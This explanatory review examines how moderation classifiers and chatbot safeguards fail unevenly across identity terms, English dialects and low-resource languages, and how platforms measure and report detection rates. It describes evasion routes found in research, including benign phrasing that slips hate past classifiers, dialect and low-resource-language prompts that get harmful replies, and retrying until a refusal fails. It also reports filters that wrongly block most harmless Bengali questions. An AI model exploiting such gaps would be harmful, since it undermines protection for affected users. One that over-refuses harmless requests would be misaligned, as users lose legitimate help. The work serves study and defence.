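These comparisons could be unfair if the sentences about one group were harder to judge than those about another. So the researchers also replaced the name of a minority with the name of the corresponding majority, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. They did this with about 26,000 pairs of artificial sentences, built from templates that Dixon and colleagues had published, and about 9,000 pairs from HateXplain. Most names of minorities raised the score. "Gay" had an especially large effect, averaging 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while names for Latino people had little effect or even lowered the score.

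The researchers then used SHAP, which masks words in different combinations to estimate how much each one contributes to the score. Words such as "gay", "Jews" and "Muslim" pushed harmless sentences over the threshold for flagging, while "lucky", "health", "brave" and similar words pulled hateful sentences below it. A writer can therefore get prejudice past some of these services by phrasing it pleasantly and not naming the target directly.

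Two of the researchers also examined about 2,000 of the errors by hand. Many false flags were neutral descriptions of a group, replies that argued against hate, or slurs that members of the targeted group used among themselves. Depending on the service, 19% to 28% of the missed hate was implicit. The researchers disagreed with some of the original labels, and for Perspective they judged 13% of the supposed false flags to be hateful, so the published error rates are somewhat too high. The services may also have improved since 2024.

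Slurs that a group has reclaimed remain a problem for more recent models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared how people and several language models and guard models judged such slurs. The models' agreement with people was close to chance and often below it. The models also differed widely from one another, and neither general-purpose nor specialized models were consistently better. According to the paper, the burden falls disproportionately on Black users.

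Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that classifiers both flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones because they judge a message by its vocabulary and not by what it does. They suggest looking for behaviour, such as a request for secrecy, a demand for payment or an attempt to isolate someone, which they expect to vary less across languages than vocabulary does. They present the idea as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and two of the three work for a company, Tuteliq. The approach seems most promising for fraud and the grooming of children, and less promising for hate speech, since a slur can be the entire offence.

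### Dialects of English

A dialect can mislead a classifier even in posts that don't mention any group. African American English has its own consistent grammar, but Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that annotators who don't speak it are more likely to label it offensive, and classifiers learn from those labels. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. Its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios of averages don't show how many harmless posts would cross a given threshold. If nearly all scores were very low, even a large ratio might produce few false flags.

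Unfamiliarity with a dialect, as well as prejudice against it, seems to lower classifiers' accuracy. Lucas and colleagues ran 20 safety classifiers on harmful and harmless content in 50 dialects of English. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Accuracy was lowest for White Zimbabwean English, at about 56%. Annotators are unlikely to be particularly prejudiced against that dialect, but few will have come across it, and few training examples will be in it.

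A small average gap can be misleading, as the same experiment shows. When the researchers put eight labelled examples in the prompt, the gap shrank to 1.8 points, but accuracy in standard American English also dropped to 67.7%. Training the classifiers on labelled dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and left an average gap of at most 0.2 points. Even then, the share of harmful items they missed was about 6 points higher in six of the dialects.

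Different filters can make opposite mistakes about the same dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) used five non-standard English dialects to test filters that screen prompts for image generators. One filter flagged harmless prompts in African American English too often, while another missed harmful content because the prompt used that dialect's syntax. The second filter also missed harmful prompts in a small test of two pairs of non-English language varieties.

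One weakness of much of this research is that the dialect text is artificial. Researchers often convert standard sentences into dialect by rule or with a language model, so that they can compare two versions with the same meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) instead started from 17,479 real tweets in the dialect and used a language model to translate them into standard English. Six language models then classified each version as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two versions received different labels in 15% to 53% of the pairs. Translation probably caused some of these differences, and the test measured sentiment rather than harm, but a model that can't reliably identify friendly tweets will also have trouble identifying threats.

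### When the chatbot itself decides

A chatbot learns during training to refuse certain requests and, unlike a classifier, may have no separate score or threshold that a developer could adjust. Its refusals also depend on whether it understood the request. A chatbot that answers a harmful request in Twi with gibberish has caused little harm, even though it didn't refuse.

Developers teach refusal partly with reward models, which score possible replies so that training can favour the better ones. Researchers test a reward model by giving it pairs of replies and checking how often it prefers the one that people preferred. Lucas and colleagues report that multilingual reward models were right only 63% to 66% of the time in languages with plenty of data, and 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages. The low-resource results are no better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the models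 provide no useful training signal in those languages.

This fits the effect of safety training, which reduced Llama 2's harmful replies in all languages but much more in high-resource ones. Before safety training, the model gave harmful replies to about 77% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 80% in low-resource ones. Afterwards, the figures were 36% and 57%. GPT-4's rate of harmful replies was 1% in English and 35% in low-resource languages.

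Lucas and colleagues conclude that the problem starts in pre-training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that later safety training can't make up for it. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that nobody collected enough examples of good and bad replies in those languages. Most of the figures come from a single 2024 paper by Shen and colleagues, and the review calls for independent replication. It also attributes an example of harmful Javanese output to GPT-5 but cites that same paper, which came out before GPT-5. These results are good evidence of how a gap can arise, but weaker evidence of its size in current chatbots.

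Oppong and colleagues looked inside four open models for signs of the same problem. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The difference is a direction associated with refusal, r. They calculated the corresponding difference, d, for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Kiswahili, and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

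retained signal = (r · d) / (r · r) × 100%

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. If harmful prompts in Hausa shifted the model's internal state exactly as harmful English prompts do, the answer would be 100%. It was below 10% for almost every combination of model and language, and negative in several cases. Kiswahili in Llama was the exception, at about 27%.

The researchers had also rewritten the translated prompts to fit local culture and idiom. The literal and localized versions produced very similar internal differences, so the poor transfer can't be due mainly to unfamiliar idioms. Oppong and colleagues take this to mean that the models interpret the content correctly but don't connect it to refusal. Mistral's answer to one harmful request, in coherent, grammatical Kiswahili, gives this view some direct support. In Twi, however, some outputs copied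 the prompt or broke into Bible verses, so a failure to interpret the prompt seems just as likely there. Much larger models may do better, since the four tested have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their developers also hadn't specifically trained them for safety in African languages.

Reward models also do worse on African American English, though by much less than on low-resource languages. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used rules to convert them to the dialect. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 points across 17 reward models, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above a reply that supplied a PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the request was in African American English. Another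 model scored a helpful reply above a flat refusal when the user asked where to have a sick dog put down, but reversed that ranking in the dialect version of the exchange.

Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models simply give lower scores to the dialect. All 17 did so with the converted text. With 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. These texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test settles the question. Still, the artificial text produced the larger effect here, whereas *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* claims that artificial dialect text understates real effects.

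Chatbots may also react to what users say about themselves. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models, Qwen and Gemma, to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. The user either claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man, or made no such claim but phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence more often for users who said they were Black than for any other group. In a statistical model, their estimated risk of refusal was 7.5 percentage points higher than that of users who said they were white.

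The low refusal rate for dialect prompts, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak", comes mostly from leaving out the user's statement of identity. Of the 1,743 failures, only 38 were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded about 29% of requests from users who said they were Black, 5% of those in African American English, and 4% of those in standard English with no stated identity. Only Singaporean English had a clearly lower rate than standard English, at under 1%. The study is decent evidence that stating an identity can change how a chatbot responds, but it doesn't show that African American English gets around safety training.

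### Which signals are weak and which are misleading

F1 and accuracy don't show whether a classifier's signal is weak or misleading, but comparing how well it ranks items with how well it classifies them at its threshold helps. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one 83% of the time, but it classified only 62% of sentences correctly at the threshold Hartmann and colleagues used. Its scores for implicit hate are informative but too low, and a lower threshold would catch much more of it. On HateXplain, Google's service scored the hateful sentence higher only 52% of the time, which is so close to chance that no threshold would separate hateful sentences from harmless ones well.

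The language gaps seem to come mostly from weak signals. This is clearest for the reward models in low-resource languages, where accuracy is no better than guessing and signal strength is therefore near zero. Weak signals probably also explain the African-language results in UbuntuGuard, since most models missed more violations and did worst in languages with little text. Some of those models may also give scores that are consistently too low in a particular language, which would be easier to fix, but F1 doesn't show whether they do.

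Identity words are misleading signals for classifiers. The word-swapping test isolates their effect well because nothing else in the sentence changes. Reclaimed slurs are also misleading signals, as the below-chance agreement shows. A classifier with no information would agree with people about as often as chance predicts, so one that agrees less often must have learned a misleading pattern.

Both faults can occur with dialects. Toxic-bert's higher scores for African American English suggest that the dialect itself pushes scores up, although Ghimire's averages can't rule out differences in content between the two samples. The low accuracy in White Zimbabwean English seems more likely to come from a lack of information. Speakers of African American English can be affected by both faults, as the two image filters show, and which error they face may depend on which company's filter they encounter.

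Hartmann and colleagues found that the same commercial services flagged too many harmless posts about LGBTQ people and missed much of the implicit hate against them. The word "gay" raises the score of the harmless posts, while many of the hateful ones contain no word the classifier has learned to associate with abuse. Correcting the score for "gay" would keep more harmless posts up, but it would not help catch hateful posts that never use the word.

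## Measuring accuracy for each group

Most of the error rates above come from test sets in which a large share of the items, often half, are harmful. Such tests can show that a classifier does worse in Luganda than in English. But to direct re-evaluation towards the worst-served groups, a platform needs to know how much harm the classifier misses in each language among real posts. Harmful posts are so rare on the platform that counting the missed ones requires labelling a huge number of posts.

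### Counting what the classifier missed

Reviewers can find out how often a classifier's flags are wrong by checking a random sample of flagged posts. The detection rate is harder to measure because reviewers also have to find the harmful posts that the classifier didn't flag, which are scattered among everything the platform left up.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of Twitter posts are hateful. Suppose native speakers label 30,000 random posts in one language. At that rate, the sample would contain about 87 hateful posts. If the classifier flagged 44 of them, its estimated detection rate would be about 50%. The standard error of a share p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.5 × 0.5/87), or 5.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each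 side, so the true detection rate could be from about 40% to 60%.

Comparing two languages is even harder because both estimates are uncertain. With 30,000 labelled posts in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so a platform could catch 55% of hateful posts in one language and 45% in the other without the test showing a clear gap. Cutting the margin for a single language from 10 points to 5 would take more than 130,000 labelled posts. If a tenth of the 30,000 posts are in a particular dialect, only about nine of those are hateful, and the margin for that dialect is about 33 points.

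The same sample contains almost 30,000 harmless posts, so it measures false flags precisely. An estimated rate of 5% would be accurate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. A platform that checks random posts will therefore notice unequal false flag rates long before it notices unequal detection rates.

Annotators' mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If they wrongly label 0.5% of the harmless posts as hateful, they add about 150 false cases to the 87 real ones. A classifier that flags half of the real cases and 5% of the false ones would then appear to detect only about 22% of hateful posts. So a classifier can appear to work poorly in a language just because the annotators were careless. It can also look more accurate than it is if it learned from the same annotators, since it may repeat their mistakes and have them counted as correct.

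### Sampling by score

Labelling costs less when a classifier's scores are used to choose which posts people label. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend sorting posts by score into bins of equal size and labelling a few from each. Most of the remaining labels then go to the bins where harmful and harmless posts are most mixed, since a bin of almost entirely harmless posts needs fewer. To estimate the overall share of harmful posts, the platform multiplies the share in each bin by the bin's share of all posts and adds up the results.

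Wei and colleagues tried this method on comments that moderators had left up in six Reddit forums, to estimate how many were personal attacks. They calculated that it would take 15% to 42% fewer labels than a simple random sample.

The savings aren't larger because most of the hateful posts a system misses have low scores. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Suppose a system flags exactly those 3.2%, so its detection rate is 50%. Labelling 1,000 flagged posts would turn up about 45 hateful ones, but labelling 1,000 unflagged posts would turn up only one or two. The best plan would still use about 85% of the labels on unflagged posts, and would reduce the 30,000 labels in the earlier example to about 20,000.

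If the scores are poor, this design no longer reduces the number of labels needed. Wei and colleagues point out that a bad classifier can't bias the estimate, because people label posts from every bin and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. But it can make the estimate less precise. Suppose a platform uses half its labels on the top 3.2% of posts in a language where the scores carry no information. Those posts are no more likely to be hateful than any others, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from a random sample half the size. The design therefore helps least in languages where the classifier performs poorly, which are also the languages where a platform most needs it.

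*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that draws one global sample a day, which can favour high-scoring items, and uses it to estimate prevalence in each country. A small country will contribute few items to such a sample, and harmful items that the classifier scores low are even less likely to be included.

Skipping low-scoring posts entirely would be the worst mistake, because the harmful posts that the classifier missed most badly would never be counted. The measured detection rate would be most inflated for the groups where the classifier performed worst. Testing only posts that users have reported could have a similar effect if some communities report less than others.

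### Translated test sets

Many developers rely instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 of them in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, published in the September issue of the Journal of Online Trust and Safety. Of the 27 that test safety, only seven focus on low-resource languages. Across all 37, the most common way to produce non-English items was to translate English ones.

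Translation can change what a benchmark item tests. SafetyBench found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. It switched to another translation service but still dropped all the questions on sensitive topics because the Chinese and English answers differed too much. LinguaSafe, another benchmark, used people and language models to correct its machine translations, which reduced the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

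Translated tests, like translated training examples, also leave out local kinds of harm. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, adds seven categories of harm specific to the country that are missing from widely used Western lists, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. In its tests, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian or in regional languages such as Javanese. Two-thirds of the safety benchmarks in the review don't adequately account for dialects or for mixing languages, so they wouldn't test a comment like the one by the man in Nairobi.

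Only five of the 27 benchmarks systematically measure false flags. One of these, CSRT, tested filters that block text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks tend to look strange. The filters would have scored very well on a benchmark with only harmful questions, but they blocked 87% of harmless questions in Bengali and 98% of harmless questions that mixed languages.

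Averages can also hide failures in individual languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 79 in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and 2 in Tamil, which is also spoken there.

Native speakers can write the test items instead, but this takes a lot of work. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, involved more than 20 institutions, and some of its languages still have fewer than 200 examples of hate speech. With 200 examples, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

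Scores on separately written tests are also hard to compare. In a hate speech competition covering four languages, the best system did better in Bodo, the language with the least data, than in English. The organizers attributed this partly to the quality of the Bodo dataset, whose annotators agreed with each other more and whose items were easier. Translated tests are less realistic, but their scores are easier to compare because they start from the same questions in every language.

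The review's scores are somewhat subjective. Mustafa rated every benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine criteria, and when Wu independently rated 12 of the benchmarks, the two gave the same score only 51% of the time. They then settled the disagreements and tightened the definitions. The counts above are therefore approximate, but the individual examples don't depend on the ratings.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

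*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics to make translated safety tests more informative. It tests whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, rather than how accurate classifiers are. If a chatbot answers a harmful request in Swahili, the chatbot may be unsafe in general, the request may be hard to recognize as harmful in any language, chatbots may perform poorly in Swahili, or the translation may be bad. A simple failure rate combines these four possible causes.

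The researchers borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a refusal is a right answer. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is:

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

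The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| θ_j | How safe model j is in general |
| δ_jL | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) model j is in language L than in English |
| β_i | How difficult prompt i is to handle safely in English |
| γ_L | How much difficulty language L adds for every model and prompt |
| τ_iL | How much extra difficulty prompt i has in language L |
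| α_i | How sharply prompt i distinguishes safer models from less safe ones |

γ_L is unrelated to signal strength, which this reference also writes as γ. For English, δ, γ_L and τ are all zero by definition.

For a model with θ = 0.92 and a prompt with α = 2.72 and β = 0, the probability of a safe response in English is σ(2.72 × 0.92), or 92%. If the model is 0.26 less safe in Bengali and the language adds 0.2 to the difficulty, the probability falls to 78%. If this particular prompt is harder in Bengali by a further 0.46, the probability falls to 50%.

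The data alone can't fully separate these effects. If every prompt were harder in Bengali by the same amount, the cause could equally well be the language or the prompts. The researchers therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least across languages and assumed their τ was close to zero. They also assumed most other prompts had a small τ unless there was strong evidence otherwise.

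The choice of anchors is a weak point. In a simulation where half of the prompts were harder in other languages and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors should have been excluded, which is worse than choosing at random. In a simulation closer to the real data, 27% should have been.

The prompts came from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests and their translations into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five companies, each at up to four settings for randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses in total.

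#### Which languages were least safe

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of the five for Anthropic's Claude. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so it is fairer to count models, and English was the least safe language for six of the 16. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22% of prompts in English and 12% in Bengali. Many GPT configurations followed the expected pattern and failed most often in Swahili or Javanese.

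Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. The researchers used another model to check Grok's responses for signs of misunderstanding and found them in 2.2%. Excluding those responses changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

Another possibility is that translation weakens requests written in English. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because 22 of 53 configurations were also least safe in English on a second dataset, XSafety. That evidence isn't decisive, since XSafety's makers also used translation. This group also had eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than the group from the first dataset, so whether a given model is least safe in English seems to depend partly on the test.

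The most useful result for targeting may be that language alone barely predicted whether a response would be safe. The researchers tested how often different methods ranked a safe response above an unsafe one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Using only each language's average failure rate succeeded 53% of the time, while the full model succeeded 94% of the time. If a company ran extra checks on every Swahili prompt because Swahili is low-resource, it would help some models much more than others. For Grok, it would do better to start with English.

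Low-resource languages did differ in consistency. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, models more often refused a prompt on some attempts and answered it on others, while English had the fewest such cases. A single test run is therefore less reliable in those languages. It can also understate the risk, because users can try again. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

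#### How much translation mattered

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a prompt in a particular language. But a few bad translations had large effects. The highest values of τ were for a request for help hot-wiring a car, which became a request for help warming one up in the Bengali translation. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found noticeable problems in 11%, although MultiJail's creators had described the translations as native.

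No native speakers rated the Swahili or Javanese translations, so their quality was measured only with automated methods. In the three languages where the researchers could compare the two, the automated measures agreed only weakly with human ratings. A noisy measure of quality makes quality look less important than it is, so the 1% estimate may be too low for Swahili and Javanese.

This result doesn't contradict Mustafa and Wu's criticism, because Zhang and colleagues measured how faithfully the translations reproduced the English requests, not what those requests left out. They did find some signs of a cultural mismatch. Native speakers thought that 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ involved ideas that were foreign to the culture or came across differently in it.

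#### Checking the judge

GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses because there were too many for people to read, so any weakness it had in a language would distort the results for that language. To check its grades, two of the researchers graded 300 of the responses, 30 in each language. Their judgments of whether a response was safe matched GPT-5.2's in 93% of cases for one researcher and 97% for the other.

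Those checks are weakest for languages such as Swahili and Javanese, where they matter most. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the researchers relied on Google Translate for the other non-English languages. The researchers agreed with GPT-5.2 on all 30 Swahili responses, but a sample that small could show no disagreements even if the true rate were 5% or 10%.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded 9,450 of the responses. The three judges disagreed most in Javanese, at 16%, compared with 9.5% in English. The failure rates also depended on the judge. One GPT-4o-mini configuration failed 6.6% of the time when graded by GPT-5.2 and 9.7% when graded by Claude. Differences of a few percentage points between languages could therefore come from the choice of judge.

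The study also can't show which chatbots refuse too much. A model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score, even though GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful English prompts as mostly or entirely harmless.

### What platforms report in the European Union

Outsiders can't draw random samples of most platforms' posts, so they depend on what the companies publish. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy in each official EU language. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), these platforms report every six months on a standard template, starting with the second half of 2025.

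Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first of these reports from eight social networks. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. (Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, which they also describe as reporting by country.)

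The table below shows the overall figures, where recall is the detection rate. The last column, which isn't in the reports, shows the share of test posts that must have been harmful if a platform's three figures all describe the same posts.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
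| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

Most of these numbers look excellent, except the recall of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's system for users' content. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% because harmful posts are so rare, even though its systems missed almost half of them. YouTube's recall of 0.15% means its systems caught fewer than two in every 1,000 harmful items, which is so low that YouTube may have calculated recall differently from the others.

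The implied shares may explain why other platforms did so much better. For every 100 harmful posts in TikTok's test set, a recall of 93.8% means about 6.2 misses and a precision of 97.6% means about 2.3 false flags, for a total of about 8.5 errors. But an accuracy of 91.8% means 8.2 errors for every 100 posts of any kind, so nearly all the posts in the set must have been harmful. The set can't be a random sample of what people post on TikTok. It may consist mainly of posts that the company's systems had already flagged, in which case the recall figure leaves out most of the harm they missed. No single set of posts could produce all three of Snapchat's figures, so the company may have averaged the results of several systems.

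Platforms have this much freedom because the law doesn't define accuracy. Before these reports came out, Wei and colleagues warned that the law left open which measure to use, who decides what is harmful, and which posts to test. They recommended reporting precision and recall separately. The platforms now report both, but the recall figures aren't comparable without a common test set. The table therefore doesn't establish that Facebook needs more re-evaluation than TikTok, since Facebook may have used a test that revealed more of its errors.

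The same problem arises between languages on a single platform. If a company tests mostly posts that its classifier has already flagged, measured recall will be high in every language, including those where the classifier misses most of the harm. Figures by country don't help much, since a figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it probably couldn't direct re-evaluation by language even if it had accurate figures.

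Useful figures would require random samples of unflagged posts in each language. At 30,000 posts per language, each report would need 720,000 labelled posts to cover the EU's 24 official languages. Each detection rate would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points if hate speech were as common as on Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues had 540,000 tweets labelled by three annotators each, so a large company could do this. But the legal requirement covers only the official languages, so it leaves out posts in Arabic, Turkish or Kiswahili, even those written inside the EU.

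## Choosing which cases to re-evaluate

Suppose a platform measures its detection rates and finds that it misses more threats in Kiswahili than in English. It can't re-examine every post, so it has to choose which ones to check. One simple rule is to send reviewers wherever the classifier has the least information. A more selective rule, from the lending research behind targeted re-evaluation, is to check the cases where the result could change the decision.

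### One budget for checks and loans

In Cai and colleagues' model, a lender pays for checks and loans out of the same budget. The lender starts with an estimate, μ, of the social value of lending to each applicant. A check replaces μ with a better estimate. The lender doesn't know the new estimate in advance, but it knows how likely each possible value is, perhaps because it has already checked a small random sample of similar applicants.

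After the checks, the lender gives a loan to everyone whose latest estimate is above a threshold, t. Cai and colleagues prove that no other allocation does better. Intuitively, a lender with enough money left for ten loans should make the ten that look most valuable.

The harder part is choosing whom to check. Let q be the chance that a check would put an applicant's estimate above t, and let e be the average value of the loan when it does. Let o be 1 if the applicant would get a loan without a check, because μ is already above t, and 0 otherwise. If the lender checks this applicant with probability p, then on average:

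value = p × q × e + (1 − p) × o × μ

cost = p × (price of a check + q × price of a loan) + (1 − p) × o × price of a loan

Both are linear functions of p, so finding the probabilities that give the highest total value within the budget is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The lender solves it for many thresholds and keeps the best result.

In the earlier example with 13 applicants, a threshold between $500 and $750 gives loans without a check to the five applicants with credit histories, whose loans are worth $750 each. That uses up the $2,000 budget and produces $3,750. With a threshold between $750 and $1,000, nobody gets a loan without a check. The eight applicants without histories have loans worth either $1,000 or nothing, and each has a 50% chance of passing. Checking one costs $50 plus an average of $200 for the loan, and produces an average of $500.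 The budget covers all eight, for an expected total of $4,000.

Checking produces $2.00 of value per dollar, compared with about $1.88 for lending to the five applicants with histories. At about $67 a check, the two returns are equal and the gain disappears.

The gain also depends on what a check can reveal. Suppose the eight loans were worth either $700 or $300, so that the average was still $500. Even the better ones would be worth less than $750, so the lender would still choose the five applicants with histories after learning everything about the other eight. Checking the eight would be worthless even if it were free. Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection*. If a decision-maker always picks the best candidate, revealing every candidate's exact quality can still produce an outcome that is far from fair.

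Cai and colleagues let the lender guarantee each group a minimum amount of value, which adds one constraint per group to the linear program. In the example, the best plan gives nothing to the five applicants with histories. If the lender has to produce at least $750 of value for them, it lends to one of them and spends the other $1,600 on checks and loans for the rest. The average total is then $3,950, which is $50 less than without the guarantee. Policymakers may disagree about the right minimum, so the researchers suggest solving the problem for a range of minimums and comparing the totals.

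The budget only has to balance on average, a simplification that matters more for a small lender than for a large platform. With eight applicants, there is a 36% chance that the checks find more than four good borrowers, and lending to all of them would exceed the budget. A platform that reviews thousands of posts a day would see much smaller swings relative to its budget.

### How much the checks gained

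Cai and colleagues first tried the method on 500 simulated applicants. Half belonged to a targeted group that the lender could check, and their average chance of repaying was 50%. The other half averaged 70%, and the lender couldn't learn any more about them. Each loan cost $1,000, and the lender had a budget of $50,000. There were four settings, in which a check cost either $25 or $100 and revealed either a lot or a little.

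If an applicant has an estimated 50% chance of repaying, a check raises that estimate above 70% about 19% of the time in the more informative settings, compared with 2% in the less informative ones. The table shows how much the lender would have to spend on checks, on average, to find one applicant whose estimate rises above 70%.

| | Check costs $25 | Check costs $100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More informative check | $130 | $530 |
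| Less informative check | $1,300 | $5,200 |

Checks were useful in the simulations when they were either cheap or informative, and most useful when they were both. They also helped more when the lender had to produce more value for the targeted group. A lender that has to lend to the group without checking anyone makes many bad loans.

The second test used 1,000 German loan records. The targeted group was the 28% of people who didn't own their home. A loan cost $1,000, a check cost $100, and the budget was $150,000. A repaid loan was worth $1,000 and a default −$200, so an unchecked loan to someone in the targeted group was worth $520 on average. If the lender had to produce $50,000 of value for that group without checks, it needed about 96 of its 150 loans, and the total value across both groups was $102,000. With checks, it could reach the $50,000 with fewer loans and lend more to the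 other group, which raised the total to $119,000.

This 17% gain depends on some generous assumptions. The researchers created the lender's lack of information by hiding data they had on the targeted group, and a check simply revealed it. They also valued each loan using a statistical model's estimate of the borrower's creditworthiness, and they had trained that model on the same people. The records are also a poor guide to lending today. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), they date from 1973 to 1975 and heavily over-represent bad loans, and the widely used version has severe coding errors. The test shows that the method can work, but the size of the gain is weak evidence of what a real lender would achieve.

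### Why the best cases are near the margin

Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a check reveals the truth. They considered aid programmes deciding who needs a limited resource, and proved that it is best to check people whose estimated probability of need falls within a single band. People above the band get the resource without a check, and people below it get neither.

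The top of the band depends only on prices:

upper limit = 1 − (price of a check ÷ price of the resource)

Giving the resource to someone with an 80% chance of needing it wastes it 20% of the time, so a check that prevents this waste is worthwhile if it costs less than 20% of the resource. At the prices in the example with 13 applicants, $50 for a check and $400 for the resource, the upper limit would be an 87.5% chance of need. The lower limit depends on how much money is left.

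Each extra check helps less than the last, because the band has to widen to include less uncertain cases. Ten more checks let the programme reach about 1.2 more people who need the resource if the band runs from 30% to 80%, but only 0.5 more if it already runs from 10% to 90%.

Choosing the right cases made a large difference in tests on real data. In one Colombian municipality, about 10% of land units contained landmines, and clearance teams could cover 10% of units. With the best prediction model and no checks, 39% of the units chosen for clearance contained landmines. Checking another 10% of units within the optimal band raised that share to 70%. Random checks, tested with a different model, raised the share only from 35% to 39%. In a similar test with US census data on low incomes, the figure rose from 65% to 80% with well-chosen checks and from 60% to 65% with random ones.

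Checks can also help a lot when the predictions are useless. In one simulation, everyone had a 50% chance of needing the resource, and there was enough for 35% of the population. Checking 35% of people raised the share of the resource that went to people in need from 50% to 75%. But this depends on need being common, because if only 0.3% of people needed the resource, the same number of checks would raise the share from 0.3% to only 0.6%.

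### Equalizing errors instead

Cai and colleagues maximize total value and use minimums to protect each group. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, instead collect extra information to equalize error rates. They wanted to replace an earlier method that randomizes some decisions in the easier-to-classify group until its error rates match the other group's. That method makes one group worse off without helping the other.

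The researchers tried two ways of allocating an information budget. The first collected more facts about everyone in the group that was harder to classify. The second kept collecting facts about each person until the estimated probability passed an upper or lower limit, or until no facts were left to collect.

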